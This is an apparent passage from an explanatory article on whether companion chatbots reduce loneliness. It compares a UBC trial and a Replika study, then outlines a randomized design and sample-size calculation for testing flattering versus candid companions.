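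Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so raters comparing the conversations for empathy would probably have preferred the chatbot. Students also reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. PsyPost notes that this improvement was similar to the human group's but did not lead to a lasting sense of belonging. A test of only empathy or immediate mood would therefore have missed the main difference between Sam and a stranger.

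Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. Students were more likely to reciprocate with a person than with Sam, which fits this idea, though the trial didn't test it directly. A simpler possibility is that a fellow student can become a friend on campus. Dunn points out that students have many chances to meet people and that a chatbot could be more valuable to someone isolated, such as an elderly person.

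After the trial, students who had texted a person were the most likely to continue, followed by those who had used the chatbot and then those who had kept a journal. Texting a person was also the only activity that had reduced loneliness. But the chatbot had done as little for loneliness as the journal, so its users may have continued because it lifted their mood.

### Studies that found relief

Other research has found that companion chatbots can reduce loneliness. PsyPost describes a study in which college students who used Replika were less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months. They also had less social anxiety, and their resilience and confidence in social situations had increased. The two groups had started at similar levels.

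This result conflicts with the UBC trial, and one possible reason is that the studies differed in length. Two weeks may be too short for a companion to help someone become more confident with other people. The studies also used different chatbots. Both relied on students' own reports of loneliness, the usual measure, but these may reflect what participants expect a companion to do for them.

A chat that leaves a lonely user calmer for the rest of the evening has helped, even if the user is just as lonely two weeks later. But a developer should describe this as short-term relief, not as a treatment for loneliness.

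### Measuring choice and benefit in the same people

Kirk and colleagues measured liking and wellbeing in the same people, and the UBC trial measured mood, loneliness and which students continued. Participants did not choose between two chatbots in either trial. A team could add that choice by having each participant chat with a flattering and a candid companion, in random order, and pick one. The team would then randomly assign each participant to one of the two for a month, regardless of their choice. It would measure loneliness before the month, after it and a few months later, and ask everyone to compare both companions again at the end.

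If everyone used their favourite companion, the team couldn't separate its effect from any differences between people who choose flattery and people who choose candour. With random assignment, only some people get their favourite, so the team can check whether the companion that wins more votes also reduces loneliness more, and whether people do better with the one they picked.

This takes many more people than a preference test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is:

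n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting a difference in loneliness of 0.2 standard deviations takes 392 people per group, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 1,568. Adjusting for each person's starting loneliness roughly halves these numbers if starting and final scores correlate at 0.7. Detecting a 60% win rate takes only 194 independent votes, which can be collected in a single afternoon.

Testing whether people do better with the companion they picked is harder still, because detecting a difference of the same size takes about four times as many people, even if participants divide evenly between the two companions. A team that can't afford such a trial could still ask its original raters to choose again after using both companions for a few weeks.
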